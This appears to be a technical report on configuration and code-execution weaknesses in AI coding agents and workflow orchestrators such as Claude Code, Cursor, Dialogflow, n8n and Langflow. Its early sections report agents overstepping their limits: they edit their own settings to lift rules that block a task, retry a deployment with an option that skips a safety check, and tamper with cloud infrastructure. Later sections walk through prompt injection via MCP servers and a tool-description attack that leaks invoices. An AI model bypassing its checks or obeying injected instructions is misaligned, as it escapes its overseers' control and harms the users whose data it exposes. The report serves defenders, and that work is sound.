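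Claude Code also limits what a settings file can do once it has been written. According to the newsletter writer Hightower, since version 2.1.142 it has ignored project settings that would turn on auto mode, but it still accepts the setting from the user's own file or from an administrator. Unlike protecting files by name, this check works whether the agent created the file, edited it or reached it under another spelling. But it covers only the settings its developers thought to include, and a user's own file is safe only if the agent cannot write to it.

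### Steered and unprompted changes

In most of the published faults, the assumed attacker uses prompt injection. This attacker doesn't need access to the user's machine, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Aim Labs pointed out that the text could come through any outside MCP server that handles external content, including those for customer support tools, issue trackers and search engines. If a programmer at the support company connected a coding agent to the support inbox, any customer could send text to the agent.

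An agent can also change its settings with no attacker involved, because a rule blocks its task. In the example of the failing test, the agent might find that it needs a forbidden command and add an exception to the rules. Anthropic calls this behavior "overeager" and lists it separately from prompt injection, honest mistakes and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. In one of the company's examples from internal use, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

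Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that agents tampered with OpenAI's cloud environment in July 2026. The tampering was part of an incident that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats as evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

The two causes, prompt injection and overeagerness, need partly different defenses. Claude Code scans web pages, files and tool results for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent when it finds them. This can help against an attacker, but not when an overeager agent has read nothing hostile. Training a model to distrust instructions in documents has the same limitation.

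Reviewing the action itself can catch both, though not reliably. When Anthropic tested the model that reviews actions in auto mode, it missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%) and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company. The first sample is small and neither test focused on settings, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often a settings change would get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request such as "get the tests passing, whatever it takes" could lead to the same mistake with a settings change.

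If the agent's account cannot change the settings file, an attempt to edit it fails whether it was prompted by a stranger's email or by the agent's own problem-solving. The block therefore works without judging anyone's intentions. Administrator-managed settings give the same protection, provided the agent's account cannot write to them.

When an agent has changed its own settings, the cause determines what needs fixing besides the settings file. If a support email steered the agent, the company has to find the email and check what else the agent did after reading it. If the agent acted unprompted, there is no attacker to look for, but the same task could produce the same change again. The altered file looks identical in both cases, so investigators need a record of what the agent read before it made the change.

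## Settings supplied by a project, a shared folder or a tool provider

Much of an orchestrator's configuration comes from someone other than its user, such as an administrator, colleagues who share a project, or a company that runs a remote MCP server. Anyone who can edit these settings can change how another person's agent behaves. An attacker with this access often doesn't need prompt injection, because the orchestrator itself reads the hostile setting.

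### How an orchestrator combines its settings

When two settings files conflict, Claude Code uses the value from the higher-ranked file. A project's shared settings rank above the user's general preferences, so a file written by a stranger can override the user's own settings. A user who knows about the conflict can override the shared value in the local settings file, or for one session with a command-line option. Claude Code has a status screen that lists the files in use, but according to Anthropic it does not show which file supplied each value.

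The ranking matters only when sources conflict. If a user has never chosen a model address, one from a low-ranking file takes effect. Because Claude Code merges permission rules instead of ranking them, each file can add permissions to those set by the others.

A remote MCP server is not part of this ranking. The settings contain its address, and the server supplies the names and descriptions of its tools when the orchestrator connects.

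| Source | Who can write to it | Whose agents it affects | When the user sees a trust question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-wide settings | Administrators, or any user if the folder is unprotected | Everyone's on that machine | Usually never |
| User settings | The user, and any program running under the user's login | The user's, in every project | Usually never |
| Project settings | Anyone who can get a change into the project | Those of everyone who opens a copy | On first opening the folder |
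| Remote MCP server | Whoever runs the server | Those of everyone connected to it | When adding the server, if at all |

Claude Code doesn't apply some project settings until the user has trusted the folder. These include most environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts, and rules that allow actions. Rules that deny actions or require a prompt apply immediately, since they can only restrict the agent further. Claude Code ignores a few project settings entirely. Since version 2.1.257, these have included the mode that skips nearly all checks.

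### The argument that trusting a folder is consent

When a programmer first opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. *TrustFall* (Utevsky, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026) reports that Anthropic regards a "yes" as consent to the project's whole configuration, including its settings file and MCP server list. On this view, a project command is a security fault only if it runs before the programmer says yes.

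Hostile settings may add little to the danger of a project that a programmer trusts, because the programmer will usually build and test it, which already runs its code with the programmer's permissions. This argument doesn't apply to a setting that takes effect before the trust prompt appears, and it is much weaker for one that somebody changes after the programmer has accepted the prompt.

### Claude Code settings that took effect too early

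CVE-2025-59536 concerned two files in the project folder, the shared settings file and the MCP server list. Claude Code normally asked the user before starting the servers on the list, but two settings let a user approve them in advance, and Claude Code accepted those settings from the project's shared settings file. Anyone who could get a change into the project could therefore add a command to the server list and approve it in the settings file.

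Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, tested this in *Caught in the Hook* with a harmless command that opened a calculator. The calculator appeared on top of the trust question before they could answer it. They reported the fault on September 3, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on September 22 by making the servers wait for the user's approval. Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), attributes the fault to a bug in the trust dialog. Utevsky gives 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

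In the second fault, CVE-2026-21852, Claude Code began sending model requests before the user had answered the trust question. A project's settings file could set the environment variable that controls where those requests go. Each request carried the user's full API key, so whoever ran the server at that address received it. The requests also seemed to include the names of files in the project and descriptions of recent changes.

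Anthropic lets customers group API keys into workspaces with shared file storage. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that someone with one key could read files that colleagues had uploaded with other keys. An attacker could also delete files or run up charges. This fault could therefore expose a whole team's storage without any code running on the victim's computer, whereas the first gave an attacker access to one programmer's machine.

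Check Point reported the second fault on October 28, 2025. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists 2.0.65 as the fixed version. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that, after the fix, Claude Code sends nothing until the user has accepted the trust prompt, while Utevsky writes that it no longer accepts the address from a project. If Claude Code only delays the requests, a hostile address could still take effect once the user accepts the prompt.

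Another program's settings caused a third fault of this kind. Claude Code ran Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, to check its version before the user had answered the trust prompt. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Yarn then read its own settings from the project, and those could name code to run. Making Claude Code wait to load its own settings would not have prevented this.

The consent argument does not apply to any of these three faults, and Anthropic treated all of them as vulnerabilities. There is no sign that attackers used the first two before the fixes. An assessment in MITRE's record of CVE-2026-21852 lists no exploitation, though it dates from the day of publication. On November 5, 2026, OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook*, a vulnerability tracker page, still listed CVE-2025-59536 as not known to be exploited.

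### What a "yes" covers

Donenfeld and Vanunu had reported an earlier fault that occurred after the user accepted the trust question. They put a hook in a project's settings, started Claude Code and accepted the question, and the hook ran without a further prompt. They had expected Claude Code to ask about the hook because the question mentioned executing files "with your permission" and Claude Code did ask before running ordinary shell commands.

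Anthropic published an advisory for this fault in August 2025, even though the command ran after the user answered "yes". The fix was a clearer warning that commands in the MCP server list might run. Utevsky found that version 2.1 replaced an explicit warning of this sort with a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project, so Anthropic appears to have removed the wording that fixed the fault. The old dialog had also let users trust a folder while leaving its MCP servers off.

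Utevsky tested four command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor's CLI. A project could make all four start its MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder, and "yes" was preselected in each trust prompt. Gemini CLI's prompt listed the servers by name and Cursor's included a general warning about MCP servers, but the prompts in Claude Code and Copilot CLI did not mention MCP servers.

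Anthropic declined Utevsky's report as outside its threat model. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may decide what a "yes" covers, but argues that users cannot tell from the question what they are agreeing to. Claude Code's question refers to reading, editing and executing files "here", whereas an MCP server can read anything the user can, including other projects and login keys. Utevsky also points out that Claude Code showed a red warning with "No, exit" preselected when a project tried to turn on the mode that skips checks, although starting an unknown program is at least as dangerous. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the warning is an additional layer of defense.

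According to Anthropic's current documentation, project MCP servers have their own approval prompt, and a downloaded project cannot approve its own servers in an untrusted folder. Once the user trusts the folder, though, the project's approvals appear to take effect, so the sequence that Utevsky describes may still be possible.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) showed that MCP servers are one of several ways for a project to run code once a user agrees to trust it. Claude Code runs Git at startup, and a project's settings could make it run a program from the project folder instead. OpenAI's Codex had started asking users to review each hook separately, but an MCP server in the same project ran without that review. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. Anthropic interprets that agreement similarly, so the remaining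 dispute is mostly about whether users know what they are agreeing to.

Attackers have used project settings to run code on developers' machines. Datadog cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects by lying about what the projects were. After the developers clicked "yes", VS Code ran a task from the project. In another case, three malicious packages for JavaScript developers installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

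Many teams run Claude Code on automated test servers, where there may be nobody to ask for consent, to examine proposed changes to a project. Utevsky found that no trust question appears there, and that Anthropic's official GitHub integration enables the project's MCP servers automatically. If a team lets the integration run on proposals from strangers, anyone who submits one can run a program with access to the server's credentials. The consent argument can still apply to whoever set up the server, but that person agreed before the proposal existed.

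### Approval that outlives what the user approved

In CVE-2025-54136, a vulnerability in Cursor, the user approved a specific command but Cursor ran a different one. Cursor asked for approval before it first used an entry in a project's MCP server list. It remembered the approval by the entry's name and didn't check whether the command had changed. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, got approval for a harmless command and then replaced it with a hostile one. Cursor ran the replacement without asking, and again each time the user opened the project.

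The attacker needed a way to change an entry the user had already approved. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor said this required either permission to write to the version of the shared project that the user was working on, or the ability to write files on the user's machine. A colleague could have such access, as could someone who had stolen a colleague's password. The fault had a severity score of 7.2, and Tenable found that nobody had exploited it before its disclosure.

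Check Point reported the problem on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 with a fix on July 29. Cursor now prompts the user for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space.

In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their coding agents kept trusting a folder after someone had changed its settings. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, all three closed the reports without treating the behavior as a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that trusting a project includes trusting its later contents, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI added that repeated questions could lead to approval fatigue, where people click "yes" without reading. Google said the behavior was intended.

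Cursor's users had approved a particular server, while users of the other three had approved a folder, which could reasonably include files that change. But Mindgard points out that the people who can change the folder also vary. If a user approves a folder in January, that approval also covers changes made by a contractor who joins in July, and the user cannot limit it to the people who were colleagues in January. A reviewer may also miss one changed word in a settings file among 40 changed files, especially if they don't know that the word starts a program.

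OpenAI's concern about fatigue is plausible, because Claude Code users already accept nearly all approval prompts. Mindgard replies that settings that start programs rarely change, so prompts about those changes would be rare. It gives no measurements, but VS Code already asks users to confirm changes to an MCP server's configuration, so the extra prompt is at least practical. Codex has since adopted part of the idea by tying approval of a hook to a hash, a short fingerprint of the hook's exact definition. The hash does not cover the contents of any script the hook names, so someone could still change the script without triggering a new prompt.

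### A Windows folder that any user could write to

In the next case, the affected user saw no prompt. Windows has a folder called ProgramData for settings that apply to everyone on a computer. By default, any standard user can create files and folders inside it. A program that keeps trusted settings there is supposed to create its own folder during installation and restrict who can write to it.

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), of the security company Cymulate, found four coding agents that did not do this in *CVE-2026-35603*. They showed that a standard user could create the missing folder and put a settings file in it. When anyone else on the computer used the agent, the agent treated the file as machine-wide settings and ran the command in it with that person's permissions. If that person was an administrator, the standard user gained an administrator's powers.

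| Tool | When the planted command ran | Reported | Vendor's response as of June 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At the start of a session | January 5, 2026 | Moved the settings to a protected folder and assigned the CVE number |
| Cursor | On an action such as sending a prompt | January 12, 2026 | No formal verdict or fix |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | On every turn the agent took | February 16, 2026 | Confirmed the behavior but committed to no fix |
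| Google's Gemini CLI | At the start of a session | Date not published | Planned "a documentation update" |

Codex CLI was the most exposed of the four. Besides running a command, the planted file could turn off the agent's sandbox and all its approval prompts.

To exploit the fault, an attacker needs an account on the same computer or malware running under one. The fault therefore matters most on shared machines, such as servers where several programmers build software. On a single-user laptop, the attacker usually has no one else's access to gain, unless an administrator sometimes logs in to fix something.

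The consent argument doesn't apply here because the victim never agreed to the file. Trusting a project folder doesn't mean trusting a machine-wide folder outside it, and the person who planted the file had no right to make decisions for everyone on the computer.

Claude Code stopped reading the old location in version 2.1.75, and Anthropic tells administrators to move their settings to the Program Files folder, which standard users cannot write to. Anthropic emailed affected customers before the change. An administrator who missed the email could have left the company's restrictions in the old folder, where the updated program would not read them.

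The CVE number covers only Claude Code, so a company that checks its computers for known CVEs could miss the same weakness in the other three tools. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend that administrators create the folders themselves and restrict who can write to them, a measure that does not depend on the vendors.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool provider can influence an agent without writing to any of the customer's files. In June 2026, Microsoft described how this might happen in a finance department that builds an agent to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The department connects the agent to a database of approved suppliers, to email and to an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the server without a separate security review.

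Later, a developer of the outside server changes the description of its tool. The tool's name and the summary people see stay the same, but the full description, which the model reads, now contains a hidden instruction to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and include a summary of them with each use of the tool, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows the instruction. The server records the invoice data and returns a normal-looking answer.

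The department, the server and the 30 invoices are illustrative. Microsoft says that the underlying techniques, which the security company Invariant Labs disclosed in April 2025, were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". It does not say how many cases there were, which organizations were affected, or whether attackers or researchers were responsible. The scenario is therefore good evidence of how such an attack would work, but weak evidence of how often it happens.

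Each step in the scenario looks permitted. The manager had approved the server, the analyst had the right to read the invoices, and the agent was allowed to send data to that address. But nobody had agreed to the new description, and the analyst may not have known that an outside company could change the agent's instructions.

A provider can change a tool's description on its server without changing the server's address in the user's local settings file. Cursor now prompts the user again when that file changes, but this would not catch a change made only on the server. Claude Code fetches a new tool list when a connected server announces a change. This saves the user from reconnecting when a provider adds a useful tool, but it can also bring in a malicious description.

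The attack is less certain to work than a planted hook, because the invoices leak only if the model follows the hidden instruction. Microsoft gives no success rate. The agent must also have permission to read invoices, which it may not need for checking bank details.

Microsoft recommends treating a change to a tool's description like a change to the agent's system prompt, with a review before it takes effect. For a remote server, the customer would need to keep a copy of the approved description and compare each new version with it. Even then, the provider could keep the same description but change what the server does with the data it receives.

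## Workflow editing rights that amount to running code

Someone who can edit a workflow can often bypass the model, because the server runs parts of the workflow as code. A hidden instruction in a tool description, by contrast, works only if the model follows it.

Suppose the reply in the support company's refund workflow opens with the customer's name, which a short formula in the greeting field looks up in the incoming message. In n8n, these formulas are called expressions and are written in JavaScript. Because JavaScript is a full programming language, the same field could hold a formula that reads files or starts programs, unless something restricts it. Many workflow tools also offer code blocks, which are steps where the author writes a longer program in JavaScript or Python.

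Code in a workflow often runs in the process that holds the stored credentials, so a person who can edit one workflow may be able to use every credential. An administrator who thinks changing an agent's greeting is like editing a document might give a temporary employee workflow editing rights without much thought.

### Rogue Agent: one editing permission, every agent in the project

Google's Dialogflow lets authors add Python code blocks to a playbook, which sets out how an agent should handle a conversation. Google runs the code in an environment that customers cannot see or control. *Rogue Agent* (2026), from the security company Varonis, describes how a person who could edit one agent could use this environment to take over others.

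The attacker needed only the `dialogflow.playbooks.update` permission, which an administrator can grant for a single agent. But all of a project's agents that used code blocks shared one environment. That environment contained a file that processed every code block before the block ran, and code blocks could overwrite the file.

Someone with the permission could therefore replace the file, and the replacement would run whenever any of those agents executed a code block. It could read the conversation so far, send it to an outside server and make the agent reply with the attacker's text, which would look as though the model had written it. In Varonis's example, the agent asks users to log in again and the attacker collects their passwords.

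If the support company had one agent for opening hours and another for payment problems, an employee allowed to edit only the first could have read customers' conversations with the second, because the permission gave access to a runtime that all the agents shared. Tenable's earlier Dialogflow finding also began with a permission, the right to edit a tool, that seemed to cover only an agent's content.

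Google's Cloud Logging did not record the overwrite. After replacing the file, the attacker could restore the original code block, and the agent would look normal in the console while the altered file kept running. Varonis calls the attack "virtually undetectable". The Hacker News is more cautious, because editing the playbook leaves a trace in the audit logs. An investigator could search these for edits by unusual users or at unusual times, but they do not show exactly what changed.

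Varonis found two related weaknesses that did not require overwriting the file. The environment could connect to any address on the internet, so code running there could send data out even if the customer had set up VPC Service Controls, which Google provides to block such transfers. The environment also gave code blocks access to a token for one of Google's own service accounts. That account had few permissions, so the token was of little immediate use.

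Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June, and Varonis published its findings on July 7. Varonis does not explain what Google changed in the environment. Google fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But nobody assigned a CVE number, so a company that relies on CVE alerts would not have been prompted to check for past abuse.

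According to The Hacker News, the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone using a developer's stolen account. Neither Varonis nor Google knows of any real attack. This is less reassuring than for most faults, because customers could not have seen the overwrite in the logs available to them.

### How n8n filtered formulas

n8n relied on a filter to keep formulas harmless. Cohen and Fogel's study, published in September 2026, examines that filter and the ways around it.

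n8n first breaks a formula down into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit inside one another. In a formula that adds a price and a shipping charge, for example, the two names sit inside an addition. The filter checks what kind of part each name sits in. If it has a rule for that kind, it normally rewrites the name so that it can refer only to approved workflow data, even if the server has a real object with the same name. n8n then turns the result into a program and applies further checks as it runs.

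The filter had rules for 25 types of JavaScript syntax tree node. Cohen and Fogel counted 72 types in ESTree, a widely used specification of these trees, so 47 had no rule. When a name appeared inside one of those 47, the filter left it unchanged instead of rejecting the formula.

Cohen and Fogel reported their first bypass on December 21, 2025. It combined several pieces of syntax in a way that the filter did not cover. n8n released a patch within 48 hours. On December 24, Cohen and Fogel reported a second bypass that used a different technique. In January, n8n released version 2.4.0 with nine security fixes.

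Another researcher, Nehorai (2026), reported two more escapes in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, one through formulas and one through Python code blocks. Nehorai's employer, the security company JFrog, disclosed them after n8n had strengthened its defenses.

On February 7, Cohen and Fogel found a single formula that got past all nine January fixes. Those fixes checked formulas as they ran, but the new formula exploited the earlier rewriting stage. It put the name of a real system object inside a type of syntax the filter had no rule for, so the filter left the name unchanged. The formula could then use the object to run commands on the server without triggering the later checks.

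n8n's developers had an automatic check that should have caught the missing rule. TypeScript, the programming language they used, can verify that a set of rules covers every possible case. But the definitions it worked from did not include this kind of part in the relevant list, so the check passed.

A language model helped find the February bypass by generating test formulas for the kinds of part that had no rules. Cohen and Fogel estimate that testing all 47 this way would take hours instead of months. A gap that nobody has noticed for years is therefore easier to find than it used to be.

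n8n released a fix on February 25. It added the missing rule and banned several dangerous names wherever they appeared.

### A form that evaluated visitors' input twice

The December and February bypasses required permission to edit a workflow. Attackers could exploit another vulnerability, CVE-2026-27493, without an account, because n8n lets authors publish forms that anyone with the URL can fill in.

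Suppose the support company publishes a returns form that asks for the customer's name on the first page and thanks them by name on the second. n8n evaluated the second page twice. It first ran the author's formula, which inserted the customer's name as ordinary text. It then searched the resulting page for formulas and ran any it found. If a customer typed a formula instead of a name, n8n ran it as if the author had written it. Any visitor could therefore do much of what an editor could do with a formula.

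A reviewer who looked at either evaluation alone would have found nothing wrong. The first never ran the visitor's text, and the second was meant for formulas written by the page's author. Cohen and Fogel call the general problem "trust laundering". Each step treats the previous step's output as trustworthy, so a stranger's text can control an action that uses the company's credentials, even though nobody decided to trust that text.

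A perfect filter would not have solved this fault, because a permitted formula could still have disclosed workflow data to the visitor. Combined with the February bypass, the fault let a stranger run commands on the server. Its severity score was 9.5, compared with 9.4 for the bypass. Only forms that displayed a visitor's earlier answers were vulnerable, and Cohen and Fogel do not estimate how many existed.

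n8n fixed the fault by removing the second evaluation. Forms did not need it, because the first had already run the author's formulas. The fault is separate from CVE-2026-21858, which n8n's *Security Advisory* covers and which belongs with the problems of exposed network interfaces.

### Model requests sent through an outsider's server

Cohen and Fogel also tested what an attacker could do after running commands on an n8n server. The n8n process held the key to the credential store, so the attacker could decrypt every stored credential. The attacker could also edit the store, and Cohen and Fogel used this to change the address saved with an AI provider's credential so that n8n sent its model requests to a server they controlled. That server forwarded each request to the real provider and returned the provider's answer.

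The workflows finished normally, and software monitoring the prompts and replies would have detected nothing unusual. The outside server could record the provider's key and the full text of every request and reply. The change survived restarts because n8n keeps its credentials in a database.

Updating n8n would fix the original vulnerability but leave the wrong address stored with the key. If an administrator who suspected a theft pasted a new key from the provider into the same entry without correcting the address, n8n would send that key to the same outside server. The company's network records might show the connections, but only someone who knew which addresses n8n was supposed to contact would recognize them as wrong.

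### Whether such a filter can be made safe

Cohen and Fogel call this type of filter "unfixable". The defender has to anticipate every dangerous thing a programming language can do, because a single omission is enough for an attacker. New JavaScript syntax may also open gaps in a list that was complete when it was written.

Two older tools for restricting code had similar problems. Oracle deprecated Java's SecurityManager, which tried to restrict what Java programs could do, after years of escapes and patches. The developers of vm2, a popular tool for confining JavaScript, abandoned it in 2023 for similar reasons. They later revived it, and a new escape was reported in 2026.

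n8n's filter has continued to follow this pattern since the February fix. The table shows the faults that let a logged-in author run code through formulas, leaving out Nehorai's. The details come from Cohen and Fogel, GCVE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* and Lutra Security's *n8n* (2026).

| Fault | When | What went wrong | Fixed in |
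|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | Published December 19, 2025 | Formulas ran without enough separation from the server | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | Found December 21 and 24, 2025 | Two techniques that the filter did not anticipate | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | Found February 7, 2026 | A kind of syntax without a rule | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-65591 | July 2026 | A gap in one of the checks on running formulas | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 |
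| CVE-2026-86083 | Published September 8, 2026 | A formula could alter a shared function that n8n used to generate code | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |

The count of 25 out of 72 is weaker evidence for the claim than this history. Cohen and Fogel confirmed an exploit for only one of the 47 kinds of syntax without rules, and they rated 31 of the 47 as unlikely to be useful. The paper also describes testing formulas for every kind without a rule in one passage, but states in another that the other 46 still need individual testing.

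A rule for every kind of syntax would not have made the filter safe either. The December 24 bypass used an ordinary function call, a kind of syntax the filter had a rule for. The February bypass relied on a feature that JavaScript has had since 2018, not on new syntax.

Despite these failures, a different filter might work. The February formula succeeded because the filter let through anything it had no rule for. A filter that rejected unknown syntax would have stopped it. Cohen and Fogel recommend this design but do not consider it sufficient on its own, since an attacker might still find a harmful combination of permitted parts. They mention expr-eval, a JavaScript library meant to evaluate formulas safely by allowing only approved operations. Researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2025.

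On this evidence, a company should not rely on this kind of filter as the only barrier between workflow authors and its stored credentials, even if the developers fix each reported fault quickly, as n8n's generally did.

### What n8n has changed

The study was out of date on one important point when it appeared. It describes n8n as still relying on the patched filter in March 2026, but n8n changed this in version 2.35, which its *Changelog* dates to August 18.

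n8n's *Expression engine* explains that the server now evaluates formulas in a V8 isolate by default. This is a compartment with its own memory inside V8, the software that runs the JavaScript. Cohen and Fogel include V8 isolates among the forms of isolation they recommend. Users still on the older 1.x series get the same default from version 1.123.73. Activepieces, another workflow builder, also recommends V8 isolation for companies that host it themselves.

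The new engine has had at least one escape of its own. According to Corgea's *n8n*, an entry in a vulnerability database, a workflow author could use a formula to interfere with the main n8n process. The stated effect was denial of service (making n8n unavailable), which is much less serious than running commands on the server. n8n fixed this before it made the engine the default. The advisory's temporary workaround was to turn the new engine off if an alternative was available, which would have sent some users back to the old engine and its faults.

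n8n had started to isolate code blocks earlier. n8n's *Task Runners for Code node* announced a public test of a separate process for JavaScript code blocks in version 1.71.0, and the secure form of this arrangement has been the default since version 2.0. Even so, n8n listed a critical escape from it among the fixes of February 2026.

Administrators can still choose the old formula engine. n8n has deprecated it and plans to remove it, but *v3.0 Breaking changes* does not mention its removal. If someone selected the old engine explicitly, perhaps because a formula behaved differently in the new one, the setting could persist through later upgrades, and checking the version number alone would not reveal it.

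The old engine is also still the default in the browser, where n8n evaluates formulas to show authors a preview. There it does not isolate formulas from the rest of the page, so a hostile formula might be able to act through the account of a colleague who opens the workflow, possibly an administrator. n8n strongly recommends a sandboxed engine for the browser, available since version 2.41.0, but administrators have to turn it on.

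In October 2026, n8n gave enterprise customers a way to block particular types of workflow step. A company could use this to keep most staff from adding code blocks. It would not remove the risk from formulas, because staff can still enter them in the fields of ordinary steps.

### Whether code execution by an author is a fault

n8n treats it as a vulnerability when an author uses a formula to run commands on the server. Its advisory on the February bypass, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026), describes the result as "unintended system command execution".

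Langflow's *Security* describes the product as a code execution platform in which workflow authors can, by design, run any Python with full access to the server process, its files and its network. Langflow does not isolate users who share a process, and its documentation describes its access controls as "designed for usability, not security enforcement". A company that wants to keep users apart must do so outside the product, for instance by giving each group a separate installation.

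There is a good case for treating code execution by logged-in users as a feature, because programmers need to run their own code to build anything unusual. *Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) describes it as Langflow's core feature. A security scanner that reports every instance of it mostly produces false alarms. The flaw Levin reported let strangers run code without logging in, which neither side of this dispute would defend.

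The documentation for Apache Airflow, an orchestrator that many companies use to process data, describes workflow authors similarly but gives more detail on the limits of their access. *Airflow Security Model* explains that workflow authors can run arbitrary code on the machines that carry out tasks, and that Airflow does not check or confine this code. It says that doing so would be "very difficult if not impossible". But authors are not supposed to run their own code in the scheduler, which decides when tasks run, or in the server behind the web interface.

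The documentation also warns that people who only configure connections to other systems may be able to run code on the task machines. An administrator could easily overlook this, since entering a server address and password does not look like programming.

Even where the limits are clear, people disagree about how serious it is to cross them. One fault, CVE-2026-25917, let an author run code in Airflow's web server by manipulating the data that tasks pass to one another. Airflow's developers rated it low severity because authors are "already highly trusted", but Corgea's *Apache Airflow allows code execution through crafted XCom payloads* lists it as high severity, with a score of 7.2. In November 2026, a comparable fault in the scheduler received a score of 8.8. According to stack.watch's *Apache AirFlow*, this fault affects companies that trust authors less than the people who manage the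 installation.

Langflow administrators can also forbid custom components, which are workflow steps containing the author's own code. Rapid7 lists a vulnerability that let authors bypass this setting by placing code in a field that Langflow did not check. Running code is an intended feature of Langflow, so it is a security breach only where an administrator has turned it off.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what workflow authors are meant to have access to. A programmer who runs Langflow alone on a laptop gains nothing by executing code there, since they already control the machine. In a shared installation, an author might gain access to colleagues' data and credentials. According to a GCVE entry on another Langflow fault, severity likewise depends on whether one person or a team uses the installation.

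n8n promises its users more separation. Since October 2026, employees have been able to use personal credentials in a team project without letting their teammates use them. An author who could run code on the server might be able to take those credentials anyway, so it makes sense for n8n to treat this as a fault. Langflow makes no such promise, and its documentation is frank about that, but a manager who sees separate accounts and access settings could reasonably assume that they protect users from one another.

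Counting critical vulnerabilities could mislead a company that is comparing products. An escape from n8n's filter receives a CVE number and a score above 9. Langflow's built-in code editor lets an author run commands on the server, but this has no CVE number because the editor is working as intended.

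## Management interfaces open to the network

On some installations, anyone on the internet can act as a workflow author and run code. Letting authors run code is a manageable risk as long as the company chooses who they are.

An orchestrator's management interface consists of the web pages where people build workflows and add credentials, and the endpoints behind those pages. An endpoint is an address on the server that accepts one kind of request, such as a request to save a workflow. A stranger can use a program to send the same requests directly to the endpoints, without opening the pages.

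Strangers can write to the tool's configuration through its management interface when the server is reachable at a public address, the login is off or easy to bypass, and an endpoint accepts workflow definitions, code or files. Suppose someone at the support company installs a workflow builder on a rented cloud server to try out an idea, and opens it to the internet so that a colleague can use it from home. The trial needs real orders, so they give the server the password for the orders database. A stranger who finds the server can submit a workflow that uses the password without having an account.

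### Operator errors, unsafe defaults and software faults

An employee who exposes a server to the internet by mistake can correct it the same day by closing off that access. An unsafe default is harder to notice. If the vendor ships the product with its login turned off, an administrator who changes nothing has an open server. The vendor can change the default in a new version, but that helps only the customers who install it. If the cause is a software fault, the program omits a check that the vendor intended, and the customer has to install an update or block access to the server until one exists.

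A tool can reasonably ship without a login for people who want to try it on a laptop and start building, since a password adds little if no other computer can reach the program. The same installation becomes a risk when it moves to a shared server with its settings unchanged. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists the visual builders Langflow and Flowise and the model server Ollama among the tools that ship without authentication, and advises companies to treat any such server on the internet as already compromised.

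A default setting can also make a software fault worse than its severity score suggests. The Langflow fault CVE-2026-5027 has a score of 8.8, which, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-5027*, assumes the attacker already has a low-privilege account. But until July 2026, a default Langflow installation gave an administrator's login to anyone who requested one.

### Langflow from 2025 to mid-2026

Attackers have exploited Langflow repeatedly. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, reports evidence of attacks on only one Langflow vulnerability before 2026. By August 11, 2026, VulnCheck had counted 12, six of which were in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. The table shows six of the 12, with the dates each appeared in VulnCheck's own list of exploited vulnerabilities and in CISA's.

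| Fault | Weak point | CVSS score | VulnCheck's list | KEV catalog | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code checking | 9.8 | April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Public workflows | 9.3 | March 19, 2026 | March 25, 2026 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Logged-in users' browsers | 9.4 | January 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 | After 1.6.9 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | File uploads | 8.8 | June 8, 2026 | Not listed by late August | 1.9.0 |
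| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login | 9.8 | August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Profile picture downloads | 8.7 | August 11, 2026 | Not listed by late August | 1.7.1 |

A company that waited for the KEV catalog before patching would have acted on CVE-2025-34291 almost four months later than one that followed VulnCheck's list, and would have had no prompt to patch two of the six vulnerabilities.

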